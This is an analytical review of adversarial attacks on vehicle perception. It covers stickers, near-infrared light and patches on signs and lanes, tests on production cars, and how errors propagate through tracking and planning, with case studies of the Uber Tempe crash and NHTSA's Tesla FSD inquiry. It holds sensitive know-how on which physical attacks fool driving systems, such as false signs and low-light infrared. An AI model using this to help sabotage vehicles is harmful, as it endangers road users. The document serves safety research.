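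These tests left out much of what a car does. Eykholt and colleagues knew the networks' weights, and they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so no detector had to find it. When they cropped less exactly, the abstract stickers made LISA-CNN give the chosen label 70% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 60%. The networks gave a wrong label, chosen or not, 90% and 100% of the time respectively, and any wrong label could be dangerous. They filmed a straight approach and made two recordings for each test.

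Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), showed that detectors of the time withstood the stickers that had fooled the classifiers. One likely reason is that a detector draws its own box around the sign, and an imprecise box can disrupt the pattern. But in December 2017, five months after the original objection, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects could fool detectors, though this required large changes. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO.

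Lu and colleagues' objection was right about the attacks available at the time, but it didn't establish a general limit. Camera movement defeats patterns designed for one view much more easily than patterns designed for many. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of altering each sign, but the attacker then needs access to the car.

### Infrared light on signs

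Some cameras respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* at the security conference NDSS. Their attack shines near-infrared light through a patterned film onto a traffic sign, so the camera records blotches on a sign that looks ordinary to drivers. The equipment costs less than $50.

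The researchers attacked four research models. Two were classifiers for cropped signs, trained on the same German and American collections that Eykholt and colleagues used. The other two were the detectors YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. The attack needs the probabilities that a model returns for many trial pictures, but not the model's weights. The researchers tried to make a model read a speed limit as lower or higher, read a stop sign as a speed limit, or give any wrong label, or to make a detector miss the sign.

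With a stationary camera indoors, all ten patterns the researchers tried for each of these aims worked. Outdoors, the success rate was between 80% and 100%, depending on the aim. Infrared light without a pattern left the label correct, so the attack depended on the pattern, not just the added brightness.

They then drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away. The attack worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h. The 100% success rate in the study's summary therefore comes from tests with a stationary camera. In one recording of 163 frames, all but one were mislabelled, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped there either.

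The conditions favoured the attacker because the cameras had no infrared filter and the light on the signs averaged only about 1,000 lux. In simulations, brighter surroundings obscured the pattern. The German-sign classifier misread a stop sign as the attacker's chosen speed limit 76% of the time at 10 lux but only about 1% of the time at 5,000 lux. Attempts to hide signs from YOLOv8 were less sensitive to brightness and still succeeded 84.5% of the time at 5,000 lux.

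Zimmer and colleagues write that many car makers leave out infrared filters because the filters make cameras worse at night. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others, but tested none of these companies' recognition systems. One of their cameras had a type of sensor used in vehicles, and nine out of ten patterns worked on it. This is evidence that the patterns can get through automotive hardware, but it doesn't show how a manufacturer's own software would interpret the image.

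### Early tests on production cars

Several teams have attacked production cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot detected them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in Teslas from 2016 read the sign as 85 mph, and cruise control began to accelerate the car. Also in 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of people and road signs, which they called phantoms, and driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye treated them as real.

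The projected pedestrian differs from the other cases because the picture does look like a person, so the classifier's label is reasonable. A human driver, however, would notice that the figure is flat and made of light. Some phantoms appeared for only a fraction of a second, which could be too short for a driver to see them.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers had no access to the system's internals, and they describe their attack as the first successful physical one on a commercial classification system.

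These tests show that an attack can work on a finished product, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed on any given car. Each test covered one or a few systems, often in versions that the makers have since replaced, and a team that finds a working attack has more reason to publish than one that doesn't.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to measure this. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the makers, they don't say which car gave which result.

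Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already worked on models other than the ones they were made for. One was the detector version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues, and the others came from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and compared the results with the published ones. They made each attack twice, once with each of two research detectors as a stand-in for the cars' unknown software.

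Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs; one recognised both. Six attacks on each of these five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car towards each altered sign three times and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should.

Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised the altered 25 mph signs.

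The success rates published in the original papers poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method by Jia and colleagues had the highest published rate on unfamiliar models, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. One of the two successes came from the method by Eykholt and colleagues, which had a published rate of only 18.9%.

Three runs per combination can't rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But 28 such attacks would be much less likely to all fail every run, so the low overall rate is more reliable than a zero for any single combination.

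Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands. Cars of the same brand may use different cameras and software.

### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

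This makes it harder to hide a sign. If the car recognises the stop sign even briefly at 25 metres, stickers that work perfectly from 20 metres onwards make no difference. Making the car see a false sign is easier, because one brief detection may be enough.

Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the chances are independent, then

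- the attack hides a real sign with probability xᵐ
- the attack makes a false sign appear with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack works half the time at each chance to detect a sign (x = 0.5), it hides a real sign through two chances 25% of the time and gets a false sign detected at least once 75% of the time. With five chances, the figures are 3.1% and 96.9%. Even an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides a sign through all five only 59% of the time.

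Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to reassess the three hiding attacks. They measured how often each attack worked in each five-metre stretch of the last 30 metres, then calculated the chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 25 to 35 mph. The first two columns of percentages in the table show results for each attack on the research model it was made for.

| Attack method | Average over all distances | Whole approach, with memory | Combinations that worked on the cars |
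|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

The attack by Eykholt and colleagues shows why the average is misleading. It hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At that closer range, a car that remembers signs would usually have recognised it.

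Zhao and colleagues had also designed an attack that creates a false stop sign. On the model it was made for, it succeeded in individual frames about a third as often as their hiding attack. With memory included, its estimated success rate rose to 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding attack. On six other research models, the estimated success rates were 64.2% for the false-sign attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

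The independence assumption probably exaggerates these differences. A pattern that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres, because the pattern and the network are the same. If an attack either worked at every distance or failed at every distance, memory would not change its success rate. Real attacks presumably fall between that case and full independence, so hiding a sign is likely to be easier than xᵐ implies, and creating one harder than it would be under independence.

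Memory has a less predictable effect on attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, such as McAfee's attack on a 35 mph sign. The attack must work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, but the last few metres matter most if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test which rule the cars follow.

### Why products resisted more often than research models

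Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars, and their calculations fit this. When they tried the three rebuilt attacks on six unfamiliar research models, the average success rate was 39.1% measured frame by frame. After they allowed for memory, the rate was 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% on the cars.

Sign memory explains the results for individual cars less well. One of the four cars had no sign memory, and all six attacks on it failed. The only car that any attack fooled had sign memory. So memory can't be the whole explanation, and with only four cars it is hard to say how much it contributes.

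Another likely reason is that the attackers didn't know the cars' software. Digital attacks are also weaker against a model the attacker hasn't seen, and a production system may differ more from a research detector than research detectors differ from each other. Wang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the cars were looking the signs up on a map, because they had put the signs up temporarily on the roof of a car park.

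The low test speed probably also helped the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, an approach that takes about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. A car that can remember a sign after one brief clear view therefore had about six times as long to get that view. In ordinary driving, even the existing attacks may succeed more than 6.67% of the time.

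They tested in sunshine of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, which suits printed patterns reasonably well but is at least 25 times as bright as the light in the physical infrared tests. An infrared attack that works at dusk or on a shaded street could well fail on a sunny afternoon.

The low rate also covers only attempts to hide signs. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that those would work more often. Tencent's stickers and the projected phantoms both made a car react to something that wasn't there. The failure of 28 hiding attacks therefore isn't evidence that production cars also resist false signs.

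### Use outside experiments

Researchers staged all of these attacks, so the results don't show how often anyone has tried one on a public road. Reports of such attacks would also be an unreliable guide to their number, because the attacks are hard to identify. Someone who finds stickers that look like graffiti can't easily tell whether they are ordinary vandalism or an attempt to fool a neural network. Projected and infrared light leave no trace once the attacker removes the lamp, so an investigator would probably need the car's own camera recordings to recognise the attack.

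Simpler sabotage, such as the bag over a stop sign that Gilmer and colleagues mention, works whether or not a car has sign memory. Someone who wants cars to stop in the wrong place can put up an ordinary stop sign. Carefully designed patterns mainly help an attacker who wants the car to make a mistake without people nearby noticing anything wrong.

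## How a wrong label becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong label in one frame does not necessarily change what a car does, because the software usually combines many frames before it plans a manoeuvre. Combining frames removes some errors and reinforces others, depending mainly on how long the cause lasts.

### Adding up ten frames

Recursive Bayesian estimation is the method behind the Bayes filter. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a stop sign ahead, the software can apply it to odds:

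1. Start with the odds left over from the previous frame or, for the first frame, with odds from a map or from experience.
2. Allow for anything that may have changed since then. A stop sign stays where it is, but a pedestrian may have stepped into the road.
3. Run the classifier on the new frame and calculate how much more probable its answer would be without a sign than with one.
4. Multiply the odds by this ratio and keep the result for the next frame.

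Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a sign. It then answers "no sign" with probability 0.95 when there is no sign and 0.05 when there is one, so each such answer multiplies the odds against a sign by 19. Ten in a row multiply the odds by 19¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹².

That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If one cause, such as a sticker, fools the classifier in every frame or in none, the ten answers are either all correct (95% of the time) or all wrong (5%). Together they give odds of 19 to 1, the same as a single frame.

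The difference matters if the car also has a map that puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a sign. A filter that treats the frames as independent would favour "no sign" after three frames, because 19³ is 6,859, which exceeds 1,000. If the errors had a single shared cause, the odds would still be about 53 to 1 in favour of a sign after all ten frames.

Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. If something hides one sign in every hundred from the classifier throughout the approach, there is at least a 1% chance of a run of "no sign" answers when a sign is present. The evidence against a sign can then never be stronger than 100 to 1, however many frames the car records. This limit can't be inferred from the 95% figure, because a classifier that misses one random frame in twenty has the same accuracy per frame as one that misses every twentieth sign completely.

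### Errors that pass and errors that stay

Filtering works well against brief errors. If the same classifier detects a sign in eight frames and then misses it in one because of glare, the filter's odds in favour of the sign fall from 19⁸ to 19⁷, which is still almost 900 million to 1. These odds are inflated if the first eight detections share a cause, but even a simple tracker that keeps an object for a few missed frames would retain the sign.

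When an object can appear suddenly, step 2 keeps the filter from becoming too certain that it is absent. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out between one frame and the next. After step 2, the odds against a pedestrian can't exceed 99 to 1, however many empty frames came before. Two frames labelled "pedestrian" are then enough to make a pedestrian more likely than not.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a brief error and a lasting one on a real car. Researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had a person stand partly in front of a stop sign while a human driver approached it. They ran five object detectors on the camera images and averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. They called an approach unsafe if this average was still below 0.75 when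 the car had only its stopping distance left, or if it fell below 0.75 after that.

At 10 mph, the average stayed above 0.75 from about 28 to 12 metres. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Vassilev and colleagues count this as unsafe because the planner might release the brakes during the dip. But the dip lasted only a second or two, so a tracker that kept the sign in memory would probably have kept the car braking.

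At 25 mph, the average stayed near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of about 19 metres, and didn't pass 0.75 until just before 13 metres. A vehicle covers those 20 metres in about 1.8 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames per second captures some 54 frames. A filter that treated those frames as independent would have put the probability of a sign at almost zero. A vote among the detectors wouldn't have helped either, because all five missed the sign. They had all learned from the same photo collection, COCO, and received the same obstructed view.

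The same cause can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on when it occurs. A car travelling at 30 mph has enough room to stop if a van hides a sign until the car is 40 metres away, but not if a sticker causes a misreading from 40 metres to 15. The tracker's design also matters, because some software discards an object's history when its label changes, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

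### A camera as a sensor with bounded error

Control engineers have long known how to keep a machine safe with an imperfect sensor if they know the largest error the sensor can make. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to cameras in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They treated the camera and its learned software as one sensor that reports a car's position with some error, then looked for a limit on that error.

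Their argument joins two inequalities:

error ≤ R₀ + S·d

d ≤ d₀ + Φ·error

Here d is the car's distance from the nearest position in the training data. R₀ is the largest error at the training positions, and S is the rate at which the error can grow as the car moves away from them. In the second line, d₀ is how far the car would stray from those positions with perfect measurements, and Φ is how far each metre of error can push the car.

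The two effects feed each other, since an error moves the car away from familiar positions and unfamiliar positions increase the error. Suppose R₀ is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2 and Φ is 2, and the planned path runs exactly through the training positions, so that d₀ is zero. The first 0.1 metres of error can move the car 0.2 metres, which adds 0.04 metres of error, which moves the car a further 0.08 metres, and so on. The additions shrink each time, and the total error can't exceed

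R₀ / (1 − S·Φ) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 metres

The car then stays within about 0.33 metres of the training positions. If S were 0.6, S·Φ would be 1.2, each round would add more than the one before, and there would be no guaranteed limit on the car's distance from those positions. Engineers can reduce Φ by making the controller respond less strongly to the camera, but the car then follows its planned path less closely.

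Dean and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that had simplified dynamics and followed a fixed route. One of their systems estimated position with a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Across 200 runs, controllers designed to meet the condition kept the car near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until the position estimates failed.

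The theory behind the guarantee measures distance from the training data in terms of the car's own state, such as its position, and assumes that this state determines the picture. A data void breaks that assumption. A car passing a burning vehicle may be exactly where it was in a training run, so d is zero, but the picture is new and R₀ gives no information about the error. The same problem arises if someone has added a sticker since training. The researchers write that they can extend many of their results to noisy pictures if the noise has only a bounded effect on the perception software, but nobody has established such a bound for adversarial examples or data voids.

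Labels raise a further difficulty because they have no small errors. When a car moves a few centimetres, the label can change from right to wrong, and no moderate value of S describes that jump.

Even for positions, measuring S takes a lot of work, because it requires a dense grid of test pictures around each training position. With ten grid points per dimension, each grid needs 100 pictures if the state has two dimensions and a million if it has six. Still, the method offers more than control policies learned purely from data. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out that such policies come with no safety guarantee.

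### Simulating the errors instead of the pictures

Testing how a car responds to perception errors normally requires a simulator to render every image and a network to process it. A perception error model skips both steps. It takes the simulator's list of objects and their true positions, then adds errors that the real perception software might make, such as missing a cyclist or misplacing a van by half a metre. The planner responds to the altered list. This needs much less computing, so engineers can run many more tests.

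A useful model has to make errors where the real system would, so it should miss distant and partly hidden objects more often than near ones in plain view. In 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues built such a model from the Apollo driving software and nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with separate error patterns for different positions around the car and degrees of occlusion.

The model must also reproduce how long errors last. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the model draws each frame independently, the chance of a miss in all ten frames of a given run is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, and the overall miss rate is still 5%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%.

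Average accuracy can also mislead because some measures penalise a misplaced box far to the side of the road as much as one directly ahead, though only the one ahead is likely to cause a crash. In 2023, Sadeghi and colleagues systematically constructed perception errors that scored well on standard quality measures but made the planner fail.

A perception error model built from recorded errors can't include errors caused by objects that nobody recorded. It can show what a planner would do when the perception software misses a burning vehicle, but only if someone thinks to add that error.

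### From a wrong distance to a collision

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) put errors directly into the output of OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which works with more than 300 car models. The software drove a simulated car at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios, such as a sudden stop ahead or another car cutting in.

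The researchers imitated two attacks, using error sizes that earlier attacks had achieved. A patch on the back of the car in front made that car seem 10 to 38 metres further away than it was, with the largest error at close range. A patch on the road changed the software's target steering curvature by 3%. They tested each error separately and both together, from two starting distances, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

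With every safeguard switched off, all 360 runs with injected errors ended in an accident. Without injected errors, the same software had accidents in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them in the scenario with the sudden stop. The injected errors therefore caused most of the accidents, but not all.

Because of the distance error, the software overestimated the gap to the car in front and kept closing it. At about two metres, it stopped detecting that car altogether and accelerated into it. In 17.5% of the runs with only this error, the car the software was driving left its lane instead, for example because it entered a bend too fast.

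The outcome depended heavily on what else could stop the car. The table gives the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

| Safeguard | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that used the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
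| Driver, limits on commands and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Emergency braking that relied on the attacked distance often failed for the same reason as the cruise control, which is the ten-frame problem with two components instead of ten frames. Adding safeguards didn't always help either. When both errors were present, a driver alone prevented more accidents than a driver with independent braking, because the simulation gave automatic braking priority over the driver, who might have steered back into the lane.

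The figure of 100% without safeguards applies only when the error is large and persists. Chen, Xiao and colleagues note that only some patches produce a wrong output, and their experiment did not include that step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* by altering the car in front in recorded driving videos and comparing OpenPilot's distance estimates before and after.

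| Change to the video | Average error within 20 m | Average error at 20–40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m |
| One gradient step | 18.34 m | 4.25 m |
| Attack that adapts a patch from frame to frame | 29.62 m | 6.73 m |
| Many gradient steps (Auto-PGD) | 34.45 m | 8.43 m |

The 38-metre error injected in the simulation is near the average error of 34 metres at close range, so an attacker who can edit the camera's pictures could plausibly cause it. It is less certain that a printed patch could. No car was reacting to the altered videos, so the second study doesn't show how many of these errors would have ended in a crash.

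Its stop-sign results call for more caution. The detector still found 89.3% of the signs under the many-step attack but only 63.1% under random noise. Either the noise was much stronger or the attack wasn't working properly, so the 89.3% isn't good evidence that the detector resists attacks.

A smaller study, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), simulated the whole chain from camera image to steering. OpenPilot steered a simulated car at 20 metres per second over a road with an adversarial patch. The patch moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, depending on the setting, which was enough to take it out of its lane.

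### Altered signs in glare and fog

Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their tests in CARLA, where a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph. One set of 972 scenarios combined five weather and light settings, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including signs with altered contrast, texture and colour. By the study's formula, the car needed about 25.5 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt. The table shows the detectors' average confidence in four of the scenarios.

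| Scenario | Confidence at 25.5 m | Where it passed 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Ordinary sign partly behind a parked ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | about 13.5 m |

If a car started responding only 8 metres from the sign, a comfortable stop would take it more than 17 metres past the sign, although harder braking would shorten that distance.

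Vassilev and colleagues describe the combination of altered sign and glare as catastrophic, but glare made no difference to the confidence at the stopping distance. This may have been a poor test of glare, because it placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night. Fog coincided with a large drop in confidence. At the critical distance, though, the parked ambulance, with no attacker and in clear weather, did as much harm as the altered sign and fog together.

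The simulated car never braked, so "unsafe" describes the detectors' confidence, not a crash or a missed stop. An average of 0.40 could mean that two detectors were certain of the sign and three missed it. If so, a car using either of the first two would have stopped. The study reports that many scenarios were safe by its criterion, but doesn't give the overall share of unsafe ones.

### How often an attack carries through

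In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched papers published between 2017 and January 2024 for attacks that changed a vehicle's behaviour, not just a network's output. Filtering reduced the 9,748 results to 21 papers, 18 about cars and three about drones. Most of the tests were in simulation.

The reported failures include collisions, sudden braking, lane departures and ignored signs. Some happened without any real object being mislabelled. For example, an attack called SlowTrack filled the picture with false detection boxes, which slowed the perception software until the car reacted too late. It caused crashes in 95% of attempts.

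These 21 papers can't show how often a perception error leads to unsafe driving, because the researchers who selected them excluded papers that reported no failure of the vehicle. One of the 21, a 2023 paper by Wang, Luo and colleagues, gives some evidence on attacks that fail. They found that existing attacks for hiding objects from a detector did not make the whole driving system fail. The designers of those attacks had ignored physical facts such as how hard a car can brake and where its camera sits. When Wang, Luo and colleagues designed an attack around those facts, the success rate rose by about 70%.

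That result agrees with the tests of sign memory on production cars, in which fooling the detector in many frames was often not enough. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research into why some attacks on a network never affect the vehicle.

The share of errors that lead to unsafe driving can range from near zero to 100%, depending on the error's size, duration and timing and on the safeguards. None of these studies gives a figure for ordinary roads.

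### Aircraft, drones and robot arms

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, is a simpler case than a car because it estimates just two quantities. It uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then steers to bring both estimates to zero.

With this design, a constant error in the network's estimate produces an equal error in the aircraft's position. If shadows on the runway make the network report a position two metres too far to the left, the controller steers right until the reported offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft two metres right of the line. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel, because the aircraft turns too slowly to follow each one.

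The feedback that Dean and colleagues analysed can make this worse. If the network also understates the offset by half a metre for every metre the aircraft is off the line, the aircraft settles four metres away instead of two. The true offset is then 4 metres, but the reported offset is 4 − 2 − (0.5 × 4) = 0, so the controller detects no error.

Drones have less margin for error because they can't stop and wait as a slow-moving aircraft on the ground can. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe two attacks on them. In one, patches in the surroundings and on moving vehicles made drones miss real obstacles and crash, veer off course, or freeze in front of objects that weren't there. In the other, one drone carried a printed patch past a second drone that was following a person, and the second drone followed the patch instead. Unlike a sticker on a sign, the moving attacker could keep the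 error going for as long as it stayed in view.

Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", directly into a robot's movements. They skip the intermediate estimates, so a separate filter has no label to check from frame to frame. As with learned driving policies, small errors can compound by leading the robot to views that its training data lacked. But a slow-moving robot arm can often stop and try again, unlike a car at 50 mph.

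### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a chain of failure exists. It can also repeat the same dangerous approach hundreds of times with one thing changed, which nobody could do with real collisions. This let Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between preventing 19% and 100% of accidents to the data that the emergency brakes received.

The numbers carry over to real roads less reliably. CARLA's pictures aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds where real ones would blur. A detector trained on photographs may fail on a rendered street because it looks unfamiliar, which would make the results too pessimistic, while the missing blur would make them too optimistic. The two drives with a real car showed similar patterns of late and unstable detection, but they are too few to confirm a rate.

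The OpenPilot tests also simplified the driver, who followed fixed rules and always reacted after the same delay. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues shortened that delay from 3.5 seconds to 1 second, the share of steering accidents the driver prevented rose from 40% to 77.5%. An estimate of how many crashes an attack would cause depends on the assumed driver as well as the network.

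## What crash investigations and recalls show

Crash investigations and recalls cover what simulations leave out, including real weather, real drivers and finished products. But they start from what a vehicle did, and several different faults can produce the same behavior. At least four failures, for example, could explain why a car drove into a flooded street.

- The sensor was degraded. Glare or spray left the camera without a usable picture.
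- The software missed the water, although the picture was clear enough to show it.
- The software misclassified the water, for example as wet asphalt.
- The software recognised deep water, and the car drove in anyway.

A better classifier could help when water is missed or mislabelled, but it can't recover an image lost to glare or stop a car whose planner continues even after water is detected. One case can involve several of these failures, since a degraded camera often leads to a missed object.

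### The Tempe crash, label by label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with added cameras, radar and lidar. Software drove it, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the label and predicted path that the software assigned to the woman at each moment.

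The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crossing also got no goal, but the software could predict that they would cross the road, though only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians while it measured their movement. Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and started again.

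| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
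| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software detected the woman when the car was still about 107 metres away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It didn't predict that her path would take her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

The discarded tracking history can't be the whole explanation. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second, from 2.6 seconds before impact, which was long enough to build a new history. The software still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her measured movement. A steady "pedestrian" label would have had no such goal, so the software might have predicted the crossing from her movement alone.

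The car may have missed its last chance to stop because of the wrong prediction 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber allowed the software to brake at no more than 7 m/s² and to increase braking by no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. This one was about 46 metres from the point of impact, so a correct prediction could have left just enough room, ignoring any delay in the brakes. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

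The software's braking rules then made things worse. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. By then it was too late to avoid it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

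The SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

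The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed the road outside a crosswalk. So the software's failure to allow for such pedestrians was a design gap that more driving data wouldn't have filled. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and phase out the one-second delay.

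The crash is weak evidence about image classifiers, because the NTSB's timeline attributes the first label to the radar and all the later ones to the lidar. It is much better evidence of how a planner can respond to unstable labels.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises it. It views the road only through cameras; Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026, when it upgraded the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports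 that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

A camera facing a low sun still delivers a full set of pixel values, and the network still produces an output from them. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software meant to detect when their view had deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, this software either failed to detect the impaired view or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

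Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update apparently wouldn't have affected the other six. In April 2025, Tesla announced that it could read the cameras' light measurements more directly and so eliminate the problem with glare. NHTSA wrote eleven months later that it had no information on when Tesla had installed this change or in which cars.

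In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with a reply due by 12 August, NHTSA came close to asking Tesla directly about data voids. It asked how many training, validation and test examples for the warning software showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and how often the software had been right and wrong. The warning software is apparently a trained classifier itself, so it could have data voids too. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, at what distance it can classify an object in fog or smoke, and why Tesla had changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

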